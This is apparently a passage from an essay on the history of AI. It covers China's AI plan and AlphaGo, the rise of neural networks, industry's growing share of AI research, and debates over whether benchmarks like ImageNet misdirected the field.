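Work on China's national AI plan began almost nine months before Ke Jie played, so his defeat can't have started it. Fudan University's *Dean Feng was elected as the expert of the compilation group* (2016) records a meeting on 1 September 2016 at which experts began work on a long-term AI strategy for 2030. Few people in China saw Ke lose, because the authorities blocked live coverage.

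The Lee Sedol match is a more plausible cause, but a good deal of planning came before it. Zeng (2020) argues in *China's Artificial Intelligence Innovation* that the national plan mostly raised existing local plans to the national level. Provinces competed for money and relabelled old projects to suit each new slogan from Beijing. The 11 plans of 2015 came out before AlphaGo was publicly known. That count uses a broad definition of AI, though. Zeng's example of an early plan, from Guangdong, is about "intelligent manufacturing", so some of these provinces may have wanted factory robots without being particularly interested in machine learning.

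Ding (2018), in *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, takes a position between the two. He calls it a myth that China's AI planning began in July 2017, but he also considers the Lee Sedol match a turning point and cites the same two professors. He reports that more Chinese AI companies started between 2014 and 2016 than in all earlier years combined, so at least part of the boom began before the match. He finds that Chinese planners paid close attention to American strategy. The White House published its own AI research plan in October 2016, while the Chinese experts were at work.

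Some analysts explained China's AI plan without mentioning Go. *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017) traces it to the habits of central planning and to a science ministry that was losing influence and needed a cause. Creemers says the plan was "not a moonshot", because it was a long wish list with no single goal.

But the people who wrote the plan did have AlphaGo in mind. In *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0* (2016), Pan Yunhe, who later headed the plan's advisory committee, lists the 4–1 result among his reasons for urging China to act. He also mentions Google's purchase of DNNresearch and the wave of American acquisitions, and he gives more space to cities, sensors and manufacturing than to Go. The match probably helped turn a collection of local and ministry projects into a national priority sooner than would otherwise have happened, though not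 immediately, since the government left AI off a list of 15 megaprojects it drew up four months later.

### Neural networks take over

Hsu writes that almost all the leading computer vision papers after AlexNet used neural networks, though he gives no count. By 2025 the AlexNet paper had more than 172,000 citations.

In a 2018 study, the French sociologists Dominique Cardon, Jean-Philippe Cointet and Antoine Mazières describe the rise of neural networks as the return of a defeated camp. They mapped which authors were cited together in the scientific literature and followed two groups over several decades: the "symbolic" group, which wrote programs that reason with explicit rules, and the "connectionist" group, which built neural networks. For much of that time, "artificial intelligence" referred to the symbolic group's work, and many people who worked on neural networks avoided the name.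 After 2012, journalists and companies applied it to neural networks, so the field's greatest public success went to people who had been pushed to its margins. The sociologists attribute the reversal largely to data and computing power that earlier neural networks had lacked.

Machine-learning conferences grew much larger. NeurIPS received 1,467 papers in 2012, 6,743 in 2019 and more than 21,000 in 2025. Tickets for the 2018 meeting sold out in less than 12 minutes.

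Meanwhile, the largest AI experiments moved from universities to companies. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that industry had built 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. About 70% of new AI PhDs in North America went into industry in 2020, compared with 21% in 2004. Krizhevsky had trained a record-breaking network in his bedroom, but by the end of the decade almost no university had the computing power to set a record.

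Joel Klinger and colleagues asked in 2020 whether all this had narrowed the subject. They sorted the AI papers on arXiv, a public archive of preprints, into topics and measured how varied the mixture was. One of their measures works like this:

diversity = sum over all pairs of topics of (share of one × share of the other × distance between them)

Suppose there are two topics, and the distance between them is 0.8. If each has half the papers, diversity is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.2. If one topic grows to 90% of the papers, diversity falls to 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.072.

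Klinger's team found that the diversity of research topics had stopped growing in the later 2010s, even as the number of papers rose fast. Papers with authors from companies covered a narrower range of topics than purely academic ones and were more influential. They concentrated on deep learning that needed a lot of data and computing, and covered health and the social effects of AI less often. This is evidence of stagnation rather than collapse, since an unfashionable topic could lose share and still gain researchers as the total number of papers grew.

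### Why a match persuaded people whom papers did not

A few months before AlexNet's victory, LeCun withdrew a paper from a leading computer vision conference. The reviewers wanted to reject the paper even though his group's convolutional network had set records on the field's standard test sets for labeling the parts of a scene. In an angry letter to the organisers, he wrote that the reviewers didn't seem to know what a convolutional network was.

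The ImageNet organisers scored the entries themselves and gave each team one number. That made the result much harder for reviewers to doubt, or to dismiss as teaching them nothing about vision, than one a team had measured for itself. Vision researchers didn't have to understand or like neural networks to see that an error rate of 16.4% was better than 26.2%. Even the doubters in Florence could try the method, and most entrants had done so by the next contest.

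The general public found a champion's defeat easier to understand than an improvement in error rates. DeepMind's *Nature* paper of January 2016 already contained most of the evidence about AlphaGo, including its 5–0 win over Fan Hui, but the Go world was not much worried. Lee Sedol said he was confident of winning "at least this time", according to the World Economic Forum's *Man vs machine* (2016). Hyung Gu Lynn, a scholar of Korea writing during the match, reports that other top professionals expected an overwhelming human victory. They were comparing AlphaGo with Fan Hui, whom they knew to be far weaker than Lee. When Lee lost, everybody who knew his record could judge how strong the program was.

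People who watch a broadcast with millions of others learn the result and also learn that everyone else knows it, which a journal article can't show them. The political scientist Michael Chwe calls this common knowledge and argues that public ceremonies exist to create it. After the match, a Korean minister needed an answer about AI because voters would ask. The size of the audience is uncertain. Hassabis says that more than 200 million people watched, which is fewer than Kai-Fu Lee claims for China alone.

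DeepMind also chose the opponent, the date and the $1 million prize for the Seoul match. It had played Fan Hui in private and announced the result three months later, and it also played AlphaStar's first professional opponents in private before announcing the results. If either program had lost, the public might never have heard about it. The victories were real, but a run of public successes is weaker evidence that a program is reliable than the same run would be if DeepMind had announced every match beforehand, as it did in Seoul.

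### Did benchmarks misdirect the field?

In 2021, *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, by Deborah Raji, Emily Bender and colleagues, harshly criticized this way of measuring progress. The title refers to a children's book in which Grover, from *Sesame Street*, visits a museum that claims to contain everything. Its rooms hold an arbitrary assortment of things, and the last door, marked "everything else", leads outside.

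Raji's team thinks researchers were wrong to treat ImageNet scores as a measure of vision in general. ImageNet is a limited collection of pictures, and its thousand categories, including 120 breeds of dog, did not come from a theory of what seeing involves. That would do no harm if researchers claimed only to sort those pictures. The team also objects that papers needed a new record to get published, which made other work, such as studying why systems fail, look less worthwhile. They want more of that work, and tests made for particular uses.

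The statistician David Donoho and the linguist Mark Liberman defend benchmarks by pointing to what came before them. In the 1960s American funders lost faith in speech recognition and machine translation, partly because nobody could tell real progress from a good demonstration. When the US defence research agency returned to the field in the 1980s, it required every team to use the same data and have a neutral referee score its system on unseen examples. This made results much harder to exaggerate, and small improvements began to add up. Donoho considers this arrangement the main reason for machine learning's success.

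An episode from 2015 supports both sides. Baidu announced an ImageNet error of 4.58%, slightly better than Google's. The organisers then found that its team had used many accounts to test its networks about 200 times in six months, although the rules allowed two tests a week. Each extra test let the team tune its system to the hidden pictures. A large company had bent the rules for a fraction of a percentage point, which is the kind of misplaced effort that Raji's team describes. But the contest had organisers to enforce its rules, and they barred Baidu for a year. The company withdrew its claim and dismissed the team's leader.

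ImageNet has ranked methods reliably, even when Recht and colleagues tested them on new photographs, and it brought attention to an unpopular method that reviewers had dismissed. But Raji's team is right that the ranking left things out. For example, a clinic in Thailand needed to know how a program would handle a blurred photograph, which it couldn't have learned from the program's position on a leaderboard.
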